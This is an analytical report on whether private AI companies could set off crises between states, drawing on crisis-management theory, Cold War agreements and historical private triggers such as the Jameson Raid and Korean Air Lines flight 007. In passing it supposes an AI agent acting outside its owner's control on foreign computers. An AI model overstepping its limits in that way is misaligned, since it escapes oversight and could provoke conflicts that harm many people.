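# Private AI companies as triggers of crises between states

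## What is an interstate crisis, and what did managing one require in the Cold War?

An interstate crisis is a confrontation in which governments see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of military hostilities. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. During the Cold War, the things most likely to cause such a confrontation between the superpowers were missiles, bombers, warships and reconnaissance planes. Governments owned these and decided when to test them, where to send them and what to reveal about them.

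Ownership is different in artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies, mainly in the United States and China, build and release the most capable systems, and both governments treat them as a matter of national security. A company could therefore alarm a rival government without any government deciding to do so. The cause might be a product launch, a claim about what a system can do, a leak, or a system that acts outside its owner's control. Governments would respond with ideas and agreements that come largely from the Cold War and rest on assumptions about who controls what.

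### What counts as a crisis

The most widely used definition comes from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, an academic catalogue of crises since the end of the First World War. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) defines a state as being in a foreign policy crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities. All three perceptions must stem from a change in the state's external or internal environment. The definition gives no number for "high". *Version 16* of the project's data set covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021 and 1,131 crisis actors, an average of just over two per crisis.

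Whether a government is in a crisis depends on what its leaders perceive, so it can be in one over a threat that does not exist. It can also be in a crisis while the government it fears has no idea that anything is wrong.

A trigger is the act or event that makes a government perceive a crisis, whoever caused it and whether or not they meant to. The project's coding rules allow for triggers from non-state actors. The rules cover armed attacks, but also economic acts, verbal acts and changes in the outside world, such as the appearance of a new weapon. Private parties have set off crises between states before.

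Whether an act triggers a crisis depends largely on the underlying quarrel between the states, so the same act by an ally may trigger nothing. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials that is current as of August 2026, names Taiwan as the most dangerous potential flash point. It also describes a Chinese tendency to assume that Washington encourages or accepts anything Taipei does that Beijing finds provocative. A government that tends to assume this may well suspect that a rival is also behind the acts of other parties, including companies.

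Many events that newspapers call crises do not meet the three conditions. A trade dispute threatens jobs and revenue and may come with a deadline, but leaders rarely expect it to lead to fighting. The United States and Japan argued over cars and semiconductors for much of the 1980s, and neither prepared for war. A market shock, such as the fall of more than a fifth in American share prices on October 19, 1987, can be sudden and severe without making any government fear an attack.

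General alarm is harder to distinguish from a crisis. When the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind in missiles, and Congress and the White House acted on that fear for years. The launch led to changes in budgets and school curricula, but not to a confrontation between the two governments. Officials in Washington did not have to respond within days, and nobody expected a war over the satellite.

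These boundaries can move, because an economic act becomes a crisis trigger once leaders conclude that time is short and that fighting is a likely response. In the summer of 1941, for example, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports to Japan. Japan's leaders watched their oil reserves run down and went to war by the end of the year.

Some writers define a crisis more broadly. The Quincy Institute's third condition can be met by either a heightened probability of military conflict or "major political-economic damage to the nation", so a crippling financial blow could count even if no one expected war. That breadth is reasonable in a manual meant to prepare officials for many kinds of emergency, but the narrower definition is more useful for AI. Most of what a company can do to a foreign government looks at first like commerce or unwelcome news about technology, and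 the broader definition would make it hard to distinguish a lost market from a risk of war.

### What managing a crisis requires

Crisis management is what governments do to protect their interests in a crisis while avoiding war. A government that avoids war by simply giving way has not managed the crisis. Swaine, a specialist on Chinese security policy, calls crisis management successful when the parties defuse some element of the crisis, above all the possibility of military conflict, while also protecting or advancing their core interests.

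Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, did much of the early work on how leaders can do this. George, Hall and Simons (1971), in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, compared American conduct over Laos in 1960–61, Cuba in 1962 and Vietnam in 1964–65. George's opening chapter dealt with presidential control of force and with principles of crisis management, and he refined those principles over the next two decades. In their later form they come to roughly the following:

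- Political leaders keep control of their own forces, down to the choice and timing of particular moves.
- They limit their aims, and limit their means to match.
- They build pauses into military operations, so that the other side has time to receive a signal, think about it and reply.
- They choose military moves that send a clear message suited to the limited aim, and avoid moves that look like preparation for a large-scale war.
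- They coordinate those moves with diplomacy, show that they are willing to negotiate and leave the opponent a way out that it can accept.

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy demanded the removal of the missiles but not of Fidel Castro's government. He began with a naval blockade instead of an air strike, which gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev several days to decide what his ships should do. When the first tanker reached the blockade line on October 25, the U.S. Navy let it through. Kennedy ended the confrontation by promising not to invade Cuba, so that Khrushchev had something to show for his retreat.

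All of this depended on communication, which was poor in 1962. Khrushchev had his letter of October 28 read out on Radio Moscow because that was quicker than sending it through the embassies. The political scientist Iain Johnston later condensed the rules into eight principles, which, as Swaine lists them, begin with direct channels of communication and clear, specific signals. The Quincy Institute's thirteen guidelines, written after more than fifteen years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers, also begin with communication. One guideline is not to treat an unanswered call as hostile, since a government may need time to agree on its reply.

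George and colleagues wrote partly to correct some members of the Kennedy administration, who had concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that an opponent would back down if the president looked firm enough. Coercion had worked in Cuba under special conditions and with great difficulty, and George did not offer the list as a recipe. President Johnson's attempt to coerce North Vietnam with air power in 1965 backfired.

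The rules also conflict with one another. In *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a Stanford dissertation on how the U.S. Navy behaved in Cold War confrontations, Bouchard (1988) identified a standing tension between direct control from the top and the freedom a captain needs when a threat appears on the radar. A captain under too much control may lose the ship, while one with too much freedom may start a fight that the president was trying to avoid.

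Still, the other requirements depend on the first. Limiting one's aims does little good if one's own pilots pursue wider ones. There is no real pause if one squadron keeps bombing, and a signal is unclear if the movements of ships and planes contradict it. Every technique on George's list works only if the leader can order a halt and the people whose actions the other side is watching will obey.

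### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant. Strategists commonly classify it by the intent behind it.

Escalation is deliberate when the actor intends to raise the stakes. For example, the United States bombed North Vietnam in 1965 to increase the pressure on Hanoi.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately carries out an act as planned but does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. A naval patrol in 1964 comes close to this. The American destroyer *Maddox* was collecting intelligence off North Vietnam, on a mission similar to those the Navy had run since 1962. Bouchard recounts that on August 1 it sailed near two islands that South Vietnamese boats supplied by the U.S. Navy had attacked thirty-six hours earlier. The Americans ran the patrols and the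 raids as separate programs. On August 2 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats closed on the destroyer at high speed, and the two sides exchanged fire. American intelligence later interpreted the attack as a sign that North Vietnam was growing more sensitive to incursions.

Accidental escalation results from something the leadership did not choose, such as a technical fault, a navigation error or a subordinate acting without orders.

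Each kind of escalation calls for a different response. Threats may deter a government from deliberate escalation, but they don't help when a pilot is lost. They can also make inadvertent escalation worse, because the threatened government believes it has done nothing unusual and sees the threat as unprovoked. A quick, believable explanation helps in both of those cases. The classification also assumes, safely enough at the time, that the person who misjudged or blundered worked for one of the two governments.

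### Four agreements and what they obliged each side to do

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow reached a series of agreements to help them explain their actions to each other and to make accidents less likely. Four of these agreements show most clearly what each government assumed about the other.

The first was the hotline, a crisis channel, meaning an agreed line that governments use to contact each other quickly in an emergency. The White House (1963) presented it as a first step to reduce the risk of war "occurring by accident or miscalculation." The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) required each government to maintain the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously and ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of any message from the other head of government. It did not require either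 government to send messages. The link was a telegraph line, not a telephone, with a radio circuit as backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and both ends had encoding equipment.

Accounts differ on when the leaders first used the hotline. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* dates the first use to the Six-Day War of 1967, while Bouchard writes that President Johnson sent Khrushchev a message over it after the attack on the *Maddox* in August 1964. Russia Matters also records that President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn President Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election, which was far from its original purpose.

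The second agreement, the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), dealt with the weapons themselves. Each side promised to maintain and improve its arrangements against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons "under its control." If an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear detonation and so to a risk of war, the two sides had to notify each other immediately, and the side that owned the weapon had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. They also had to notify each other if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. Each had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. They were to use the hotline for urgent messages.

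This was a candid document for two hostile powers. The U.S. Department of State explained that, even with elaborate precautions, a technical malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorized action could conceivably trigger a nuclear war. Both governments had in effect admitted that they might temporarily lose control of a weapon, but they had not imagined a weapon that neither of them had ever controlled.

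The third agreement, on incidents at sea, came out of a decade of dangerous harassment between the two navies, in which ships bumped each other and aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making passes at an American carrier, killing its whole crew. According to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), the 1972 accord required ships to stay well clear of each other, keep out of the other side's formations and use agreed signals. It banned simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships and shining lights on the other ship's bridge. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the accord also called for notice of dangerous activities, generally three to five days ahead, reports of incidents through the naval attachés in each capital, and a yearly meeting to review the record.

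The agreement seems to have worked. Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years. In 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the two countries sent nearly 150 warships into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. Relations between Washington and Moscow were already improving in those years, so the agreement was probably not the only cause. But officers had good reason to avoid near-collisions, because they would have to explain them at annual meetings.

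Pedrozo, a retired Navy captain who had advised on talks with China, nonetheless opposed a similar agreement between the United States and China. One of his reasons is directly relevant to private companies. The agreement is between two navies, but most of the Chinese harassment of American ships came from civilian law enforcement agencies, fishing trawlers and small cargo vessels. In March 2009 two commercial cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, and then stopped in front of it. Chinese government vessels were directing the cargo ships, so Beijing could have called them off, but an agreement between navies would not have applied to them. A 1973 protocol to the American-Soviet agreement barred each side from simulating attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships, but it put no duties on the civilian crews.

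The last of the four, the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), covered every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The 1971 agreement had covered only launches that left a country's territory in the other's direction. Under the 1988 agreement, each side had to give at least twenty-four hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. A notice was valid for four days, so a short delay didn't require a new one. For a submarine launch, a side had to name only a quarter of the ocean or a body of water, which let the navies keep their submarines hidden. The notices went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which a 1987 agreement had set up in both capitals. According to the United Nations copy of that agreement, each center operates on behalf of its government and under that government's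 control.

Washington and Moscow still exchange these notices. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) counts prior notification among the most important tools now available for reducing risk, at a time when the outlook for wider arms control is poor. Notification does not always work, even between governments, as Russia's alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 showed.

The four agreements require much the same abilities. To give a day's notice of a missile launch, a government must know about the launch a day ahead. To render a stray weapon harmless, it must know whose weapon it is and have people who can reach it. A promise that ships will keep their distance holds only if their captains obey orders to do so. The hotline has few formal requirements, but a head of government who uses it to explain an incident must first find out what happened. A state that owned the missiles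 and paid the crews could do all of this without much difficulty.

### Did governments really hold the weapons?

The claim that states controlled strategic weapons needs to be tested against two groups, the companies that built the weapons and the soldiers who operated them.

Private companies built much of the American arsenal. Boeing built the Minuteman missile, Lockheed built the Polaris missile and the U-2 spy plane, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. These contractors lobbied for their products and had some influence on what the government bought. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept fissionable material in government ownership and required the president's consent to produce weapons. The government decided whether to use the weapons, and a contractor could not test a warhead on its own, sell one abroad or decide when to reveal it to the world.

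It holds less well for the soldiers. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby of the U.S. Air Force flew a U-2 from Alaska to the North Pole to collect air samples that might contain traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and on the way back he strayed over the Chukotka Peninsula in the Soviet Far East. No one in Washington had meant any American plane to enter Soviet airspace that day. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the American fighters sent to bring him home carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads because of the crisis alert. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska.

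It was not the only lapse. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without asking Moscow, killing its pilot. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower had authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons on their own if an attack cut them off from the president. State control was a matter of degree, and for a few hours in October 1962 both leaders had less of it than they wanted.

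Bouchard gives a general account of how this happens. In a crisis the two sides interact at three levels: national leaders with national leaders, major commands with major commands, and forces on the scene with the forces in front of them. These levels can come apart, so that the people on the scene make decisions that their leaders would not have made. He lists seven possible causes:

- failures in communication and the flow of information
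- impaired decision-making at the top
- events that move too fast on the scene
- vague or contradictory orders
- orders that do not suit the tactical situation
- badly drawn standing guidance, such as rules of engagement
- deliberate disobedience

All seven are faults in a chain of command, which a government can repair. The aftermath of Maultsby's flight shows how. On October 28 Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the intruder for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied the same day that the plane had been sampling air, carried neither weapons nor cameras, and had strayed because the pilot made a serious navigational error. He expressed regret and promised to see that every precaution was taken against another incident. Kennedy could find out what had happened within a day and promise that it would not recur because the pilot and the base were part of the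 Air Force, which took his orders.

The other side also has to be willing to believe that an attack was a mistake. A government may give its rival the benefit of the doubt once, but it is less likely to do so again within days. Bouchard recounts that when torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, American leaders thought a local commander might have acted without authority. Johnson ruled out reprisals and told his aides to play the matter down. Two days later, on August 4, the Navy reported a second attack, which historians now generally believe never took place, and Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam.

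### The companies and what they build

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general AI models, which are computer systems that can write, program and work through problems across many fields. The best-known American-owned ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These companies usually decide for themselves when a model is ready and what to say about it. A capability announcement is a company's public statement of what its AI can do, whether or not the company releases it. The announcement may be meant for customers and investors, but foreign intelligence services can read it too.

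A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, which lets them cut off a user or withdraw the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A company cannot undo such a release because it cannot recall the copies. Theft or a leak can have much the same effect without the company's consent. A government can take a missile off alert, but it has no comparable way to withdraw a file that thousands of strangers already hold.

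An AI agent is an AI system that uses computers and networks to carry out tasks with many steps. A person might ask one to find and fix the faults in a company's software, and the agent would then read the code, run programs and contact other machines with little or no further instruction. If the agent goes wrong, it may do so on computers in another country, whose owners could mistake its actions for an intrusion by a hostile state.

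Unlike a pilot such as Maultsby, engineers at these companies do not take orders from a president or a party secretary, although both governments have laws and other means of pressure that narrow the difference. After an alarming release, or an attack by a stray AI agent, a head of government might not know what had happened, might have to ask the company, and might be unable to promise that it would not happen again. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to establish runs between the two governments, as the hotline did.

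The question is whether governments can manage a crisis that a private company could start, when the company takes no part in their negotiations and they have no crisis channel to it. The United States and China are the main case because they are home to most of the companies concerned and each already suspects the other's intentions.

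## Have private parties set off crises between states before?

Private parties have set off confrontations between states several times, though the rate is hard to estimate. The International Crisis Behavior data are the obvious source for an estimate, because they record who set off each crisis.

### What the crisis data count

Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, sorted the triggers of 434 crises by source. They coded a trigger by a single state with that state's country code. They used 995 for an event inside the country in crisis, 996 for an act by a non-state actor, and 997 for a joint act by several states, such as an arms deal.

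Code 996 covers both organizations of governments and armed movements. The codebook's examples are the United Nations, regional organizations, the oil cartel OPEC, the Palestine Liberation Organization and rebel forces. Companies, newspapers and private citizens have no separate code, so a count of the 996s would not show how many crises businesses had set off. It would not even give an upper limit, because a crisis that began with a private act can be coded under the government that reacted to it. For example, Japan's purchase of three disputed islands in 2012 was the act of a state, although it followed a private family's decision to sell.

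*Revisiting the democratic peace practice*, a study of 447 crises between 1918 and 2005, found that about half involved non-state actors alongside states. That figure measures involvement in a crisis, not whether a non-state actor started it. The non-state actors that researchers have studied most closely are also very different from software companies. *Powerful Actors Make a Difference* (Mishali-Ram, 2009) examined 120 crises in which ethnic groups took part and scored each group's power partly by its fighters and weapons. Its examples include Hezbollah and, among non-ethnic groups, the Vietcong and the Nicaraguan Contras.

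One worrying finding, from Andersen-Rodgers's *No table necessary?* (2015), is that governments in the same crisis data turned to violence more often when a non-state actor set off the crisis than when another state did. His explanation is that governments know less about such actors, have less reason to trust their promises and face more political damage at home for backing down. Part of this would apply to a company, since a foreign government can't easily learn its plans. But a company has an address, assets and a government above it that can be held to account, which a guerrilla movement often lacks. And if many of the non-state actors in the data used force first, some of the violence that followed was a response to that force.

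Private acts also seem likely to produce one-sided crises, in which one government believes it is in a crisis and its main adversary does not (Hewitt and Wilkenfeld 1999, *One-Sided Crises in the International System*). A government that has done nothing itself has little reason to think anything is wrong, so it may be slow to offer an explanation. The ICB Project lists 109 one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, roughly a quarter of the crises it recorded for those years.

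Since the data give no rate for companies, the evidence has to come from individual cases.

### A raid and an airliner

In the 1890s the British South Africa Company, which the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes had founded, governed much of what is now Zimbabwe under a royal charter and kept its own armed police. On December 29, 1895, Leander Starr Jameson, the company's administrator there, led about five hundred men into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic with rich goldfields. He meant to support a rising by British and other foreign residents of Johannesburg. The rising did not happen, Boer forces surrounded the column, and Jameson surrendered on January 2.

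Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, repudiated the raid within days. But he had known that Rhodes expected a rising, and that autumn his office had given the company the strip of borderland from which Jameson set out. A parliamentary inquiry cleared Chamberlain in 1897, but historians still argue about how much he knew. Rhodes was both the head of the company and the prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony, which made it hard for anyone abroad to distinguish the company's actions from the empire's.

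Germany, which had its own ambitions in southern Africa, told its ambassador to ask whether the British government approved of the raid and to break off relations if it did. The British government said it did not. On January 3 Kaiser Wilhelm II nevertheless sent a telegram to the Transvaal's president, Paul Kruger, congratulating him on defending his country without calling on "friendly powers." The British press took this as a claim that Germany had a right to intervene, and the Royal Navy assembled a squadron for emergencies. The Kaiser then wrote a soothing letter to Queen Victoria, his grandmother, and the confrontation faded within weeks. Rhodes resigned as prime minister, and a London court sent Jameson to prison. The Transvaal bought more weapons, and in 1899 it went to war with Britain.

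Unlike Jameson, the crew of Korean Air Lines flight 007 crossed a border by accident. On September 1, 1983, the privately owned airline's Boeing 747 was flying from Anchorage to Seoul when it drifted hundreds of kilometers off course, probably because the crew had not connected the autopilot to the navigation system. It passed over the Kamchatka Peninsula and then Sakhalin, where the Soviet Union had important military bases. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

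No government had sent the plane there. Civilian controllers could not follow it on radar across the ocean, and nobody warned the crew. An American reconnaissance plane had flown near Kamchatka that night, and Soviet controllers seem to have confused the two at first. The Soviet government initially avoided admitting that it had shot anything down, then called the flight an American spying mission. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, repeated that charge at the end of September.

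President Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity, but his sanctions were modest and he kept the arms control talks going. Relations were already poor and got worse that autumn, but neither side prepared to fight over the airliner. Meanwhile, Soviet searchers found the flight recorders, which Moscow kept secret until 1992. In 1985 the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed to link their air traffic control centers around the North Pacific so that controllers could speak to one another.

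In an earlier case of this sort in the crisis data, Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan airliner in February 1973 after it strayed over the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel occupied at the time. Brecher and Wilkenfeld recorded no communication between the two governments in the crisis that followed.

### Cartoons and a map

A private party can also cause trouble abroad without moving anything across a border. On September 30, 2005, the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published twelve cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad, whom many Muslims believe nobody should depict. In October the ambassadors of several mostly Muslim countries asked to meet the prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, and urged his government to act against those responsible. Rasmussen refused to meet them, replying that the government had no means of influencing the press and that anyone who objected could go to court. Denmark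 had a blasphemy law at the time, but prosecutors decided that the cartoons had not broken it.

This sounded like an excuse to governments that supervised their own newspapers. Saudi Arabia recalled its ambassador in January 2006, Libya closed its embassy, and shoppers across the Middle East boycotted Danish goods. In early February crowds set fire to Danish diplomatic offices in Damascus and Beirut. Well over a hundred people died in riots in several countries, many of them in Nigeria. The newspaper apologized for the offense but not for publishing, and the boycott weakened over the spring. The dispute was Denmark's worst diplomatic trouble in decades, but it falls short of an interstate crisis because no government seems to have expected a war with Denmark.

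In the autumn of 2010 Nicaragua was dredging the San Juan River, which runs along part of its border with Costa Rica, and sent soldiers to a patch of wetland that Costa Rica regarded as its own. Edén Pastora, the former guerrilla commander in charge of the dredging, pointed out that Google Maps showed the land as Nicaraguan. Google found that its border was wrong by up to 2.7 kilometers because of faulty data from the U.S. State Department. It promised to correct the map, and Nicaragua's foreign minister asked the company not to change it.

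Some newspapers overstated Google's role by presenting this as an invasion the company had caused. Nicaragua based its legal case on an 1858 treaty and later rulings by an American arbitrator, and Pastora used the map as a convenient extra argument. Costa Rica, which has no army, sent police to the area and took the case to the International Court of Justice. In 2015 the court ruled that the land was Costa Rican, and it later ordered Nicaragua to pay about $379,000 in compensation. Neither government appears to have suspected Washington of planting the error.

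A government's map can do more damage than a private one. In 1937 Nicaragua issued a postage stamp that marked land held by Honduras as disputed territory. The two countries came close to fighting, and Brecher and Wilkenfeld credit mediation by the United States, Costa Rica and Venezuela with preventing it.

### Islands and satellites

The Senkaku Islands are uninhabited islets in the East China Sea. Japan administers them, but China and Taiwan also claim them, and China calls them the Diaoyu Islands. Until 2012 a Japanese family, the Kuriharas, owned three of the islands and rented them to the Japanese government, which kept visitors away. In April of that year Shintaro Ishihara, the nationalist governor of Tokyo, announced on a visit to Washington that his city would buy the three islands. He wanted to build on them, and the public sent him more than a billion yen in donations.

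Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda feared that Ishihara would provoke China, so he decided that the national government should buy the islands first and leave them empty. On September 9 the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, warned Noda in person against the purchase. Two days later Noda's government signed the contract to buy the islands for 2.05 billion yen.

Under Japanese law, the sale changed only the name on the title deed, but Beijing saw Japan strengthening its claim to Chinese territory. Many Chinese commentators thought Noda and Ishihara were partners playing different roles. Protesters in scores of Chinese cities attacked Japanese shops and cars. China began regularly sending government ships into the waters around the islands, and in January 2013, according to Tokyo, a Chinese frigate aimed its weapons radar at a Japanese destroyer. The two governments issued a cautious joint understanding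 in November 2014 and opened a communication system for their forces at sea and in the air in 2018, but the Chinese patrols continued.

The last case took place during the war in Ukraine. Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, the American rocket company controlled by Elon Musk. Ukraine's forces came to depend on it after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, they sent explosive drone boats, steered through Starlink, toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The service did not work near the peninsula, and Musk refused Ukrainian officials' request to switch it on. The boats lost their connection and drifted ashore.

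Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut off, then corrected himself, saying it had never been on. Musk later said that agreeing to turn it on would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He had also spoken to the Russian ambassador in Washington and feared a nuclear response. It is unclear how far the American government could have directed him either way. The Pentagon did not yet have a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, although Musk argued that American sanctions on Crimea barred him from offering service there without official approval.

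Musk's refusal did not trigger a crisis and may have prevented an escalation. Ukraine still attacked Sevastopol with drones at the end of October. That month, a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites used in the war could become legitimate targets for retaliation. The Pentagon signed a Starlink contract in 2023.

| Case | Private party | Could its government have stopped the act? | Did the rival see a state behind it? | Did governments expect to fight each other? |
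|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jameson Raid, 1895–96 | British South Africa Company | Probably, if Chamberlain had opposed the plan early | Germany suspected it, with some reason | Britain and Germany, briefly |
| Flight 007, 1983 | Korean Air Lines | Only if someone had noticed the error | The Soviet Union said so | Tension rose, but not to that point over the airliner |
| Danish cartoons, 2005–06 | *Jyllands-Posten* | Not before publication | Several governments held Denmark responsible | No |
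| Border map, 2010 | Google | Washington could have supplied correct data | Apparently not | Costa Rica feared it, because of the soldiers |
| Senkaku Islands, 2012 | The Kurihara family | Yes, and it bought the islands to do so | China did | Both sides took the risk seriously |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | SpaceX | Unclear | Russia threatened commercial satellites | A war was already under way |

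On a strict reading, only the raid and the islands led to a crisis between the private party's government and a rival power, and a government's own purchase triggered the islands crisis. Flight 007 is a borderline case.

### Do rivals believe that a private act is private?

Governments often do not see whoever triggered a crisis as the source of the threat, and the crisis data list the two separately. When domestic opponents rose against Lebanon's government in 1958, the government saw Nasser's Egypt as the real threat. In the Guatemalan crisis of 1954, Washington saw the threat as coming from the Soviet Union rather than Guatemala. These examples show that leaders look for a sponsor, but the data cannot show how often, because Brecher and Wilkenfeld's rules require coders to name a foreign state as the source of the threat for any trigger inside a country. Part of the pattern therefore comes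 from the coding.

The six cases suggest that such doubt has several causes. Sometimes it is justified, as Germany's was about Chamberlain. Western governments also had good reason to wonder how a crowd could burn an embassy in Damascus, where the police seldom tolerated protests the state disliked. Sometimes officials judge a foreign country by their own, as when governments that controlled their press assumed that the Danish government could control its press too.

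A government can also benefit from voicing suspicion. Moscow used the charge of spying to defend killing 269 people, and Soviet ministers advised Andropov to hide the flight recorders because the West could use them against the Soviet account. Soviet officers may well have believed that night that they were following a military plane, but their leaders' later statements are weaker evidence of what anyone believed.

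A denial did little good in most of these cases. The British government disowned Jameson at once, but the Kaiser still sent his telegram to Kruger, and Rasmussen's explanation of press freedom did not satisfy the ambassadors. The British denial did have some value, since Germany stayed at peace after it. It also helped that Britain could put Jameson on trial, because a government can back up its denial by punishing the private party. Rasmussen neither had nor wanted the power to do this.

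### What happens when the government takes over

Noda bought the islands to avoid a confrontation, but the purchase set off a worse one. The Kuriharas had bought the islands from another Japanese family, mostly in the 1970s, and that sale caused no comparable outcry, although China already claimed the islands. Beijing could overlook a deal between two families more easily than a purchase by the Japanese state.

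Noda may still have been right to step in. If he hadn't, Ishihara might have built a harbor on the islands, and China might have reacted at least as strongly. Noda may have erred instead in acting two days after Hu's warning, or in believing that Beijing would accept his explanation.

The other cases give the lesson only limited support. After the Jameson Raid, the British government put the company's armed police under an imperial officer, which made a second private invasion less likely and caused no new quarrel with Germany. The Pentagon's contract with SpaceX brought Starlink closer to the American military, but Russia did not treat the signing as a new provocation. Public ownership was especially provocative in the East China Sea because the dispute was over which state the islands belonged to. A government that nationalized an AI company might face a similar reaction if its rival saw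 the move as preparation for military use.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Few of these episodes changed the balance of power. An airliner off its course, a page of cartoons or a faulty border on a website can insult or frighten a government, but it doesn't make the other side lastingly stronger. The Soviet Union had nothing more to fear from flight 007 after shooting it down. If a company builds a much more capable AI system, a rival state may worry less about the announcement than about the power the system could give the company's home country, and an apology would not remove that worry. Jameson's raid is the closest precedent, since control of the Transvaal's gold would have strengthened Britain in southern Africa for decades, and it is also the case in which the larger quarrel ended in war.

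Most of the private parties also had little power in the fields where they caused trouble. Korean Air Lines had no military secrets, and *Jyllands-Posten* had no influence over Danish foreign policy. Only the chartered company and SpaceX controlled something that a government needed and could not quickly replace. Those companies are better guides to AI companies than the others, but they are only two cases.

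A more serious problem is that people remember such cases because trouble followed. Acts that everyone ignored leave hardly any trace. The ICB Project also offers data on near crises, which fall short of its full definition of a crisis, but even those include only cases in which a government reacted.

Some of the six cases resemble other incidents that did not become crises. In April 1978 another Korean Air Lines plane, flying from Paris to Seoul, turned the wrong way and entered Soviet airspace near Murmansk. A Soviet fighter fired on it and killed two passengers, the pilot landed on a frozen lake, and Moscow released the survivors within days. On October 17, 2005, the Egyptian newspaper *Al Fagr* reprinted several of the Danish cartoons, and hardly anyone protested. In February 2010 Cambodia complained to Google about how its maps drew the border with Thailand near the temple of Preah Vihear.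 The two armies had already exchanged fire there, but the complaint led to no new battle.

In each of these pairs, similar private acts had different results. Relations between Washington and Moscow were far worse in 1983 than in 1978, and the cartoons became an international dispute only after governments and clerics had campaigned for months.

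## How could a company's launch, claim or leak alarm a rival government?

A rival government reacts to what it thinks a company's act means, often on poor evidence. Its officials have to judge how capable the AI system is, what the company and its government intend to do with it, and whether that government was behind the act. If they conclude that their country is in danger and that waiting will make the danger worse, they have two of the three perceptions that make up a crisis. An existing quarrel may also lead them to expect fighting, which is the third.

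A rival government will find it especially hard to judge what a company's AI can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of a system's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. An analyst in 1962 could count missile launchers in a photograph of Cuba, but a photograph of a data center does not show what the models inside it can do. Intentions are just as hard to judge. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has warned that a company's motives may differ from those of the state where it is headquartered, and that some signals are unintentional.

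### A product launch

Once a company releases a model, a rival government can test it within days. The government's engineers can buy access through an intermediary in another country or, if the weights are open, run the model on their own computers.

Such tests show only the least the model can do, because the engineers may not find the best way to use it. The company may also have trained the public version to refuse certain requests, such as writing software for an attack, and the rival may suspect that the home country's military has a version that does not refuse. The model must have existed for some time before its launch, so the rival also has to guess what the company has built since.

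A launch is weak evidence of a government's intent, because companies launch products to make money. But officials who look for signs of state backing can usually find some. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Americans can point to similar ties in China, where private firms lead in selling DeepSeek-based tools to the armed forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. These ties don't show that anyone in government chose what to launch or when. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. It describes how companies wage price wars and provincial governments finance competing firms.

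Foreign observers have seen a state behind a company's product before. AlphaGo, a system from the London company DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. According to research by Xiao (2025), cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, although the system played a board game and DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company.

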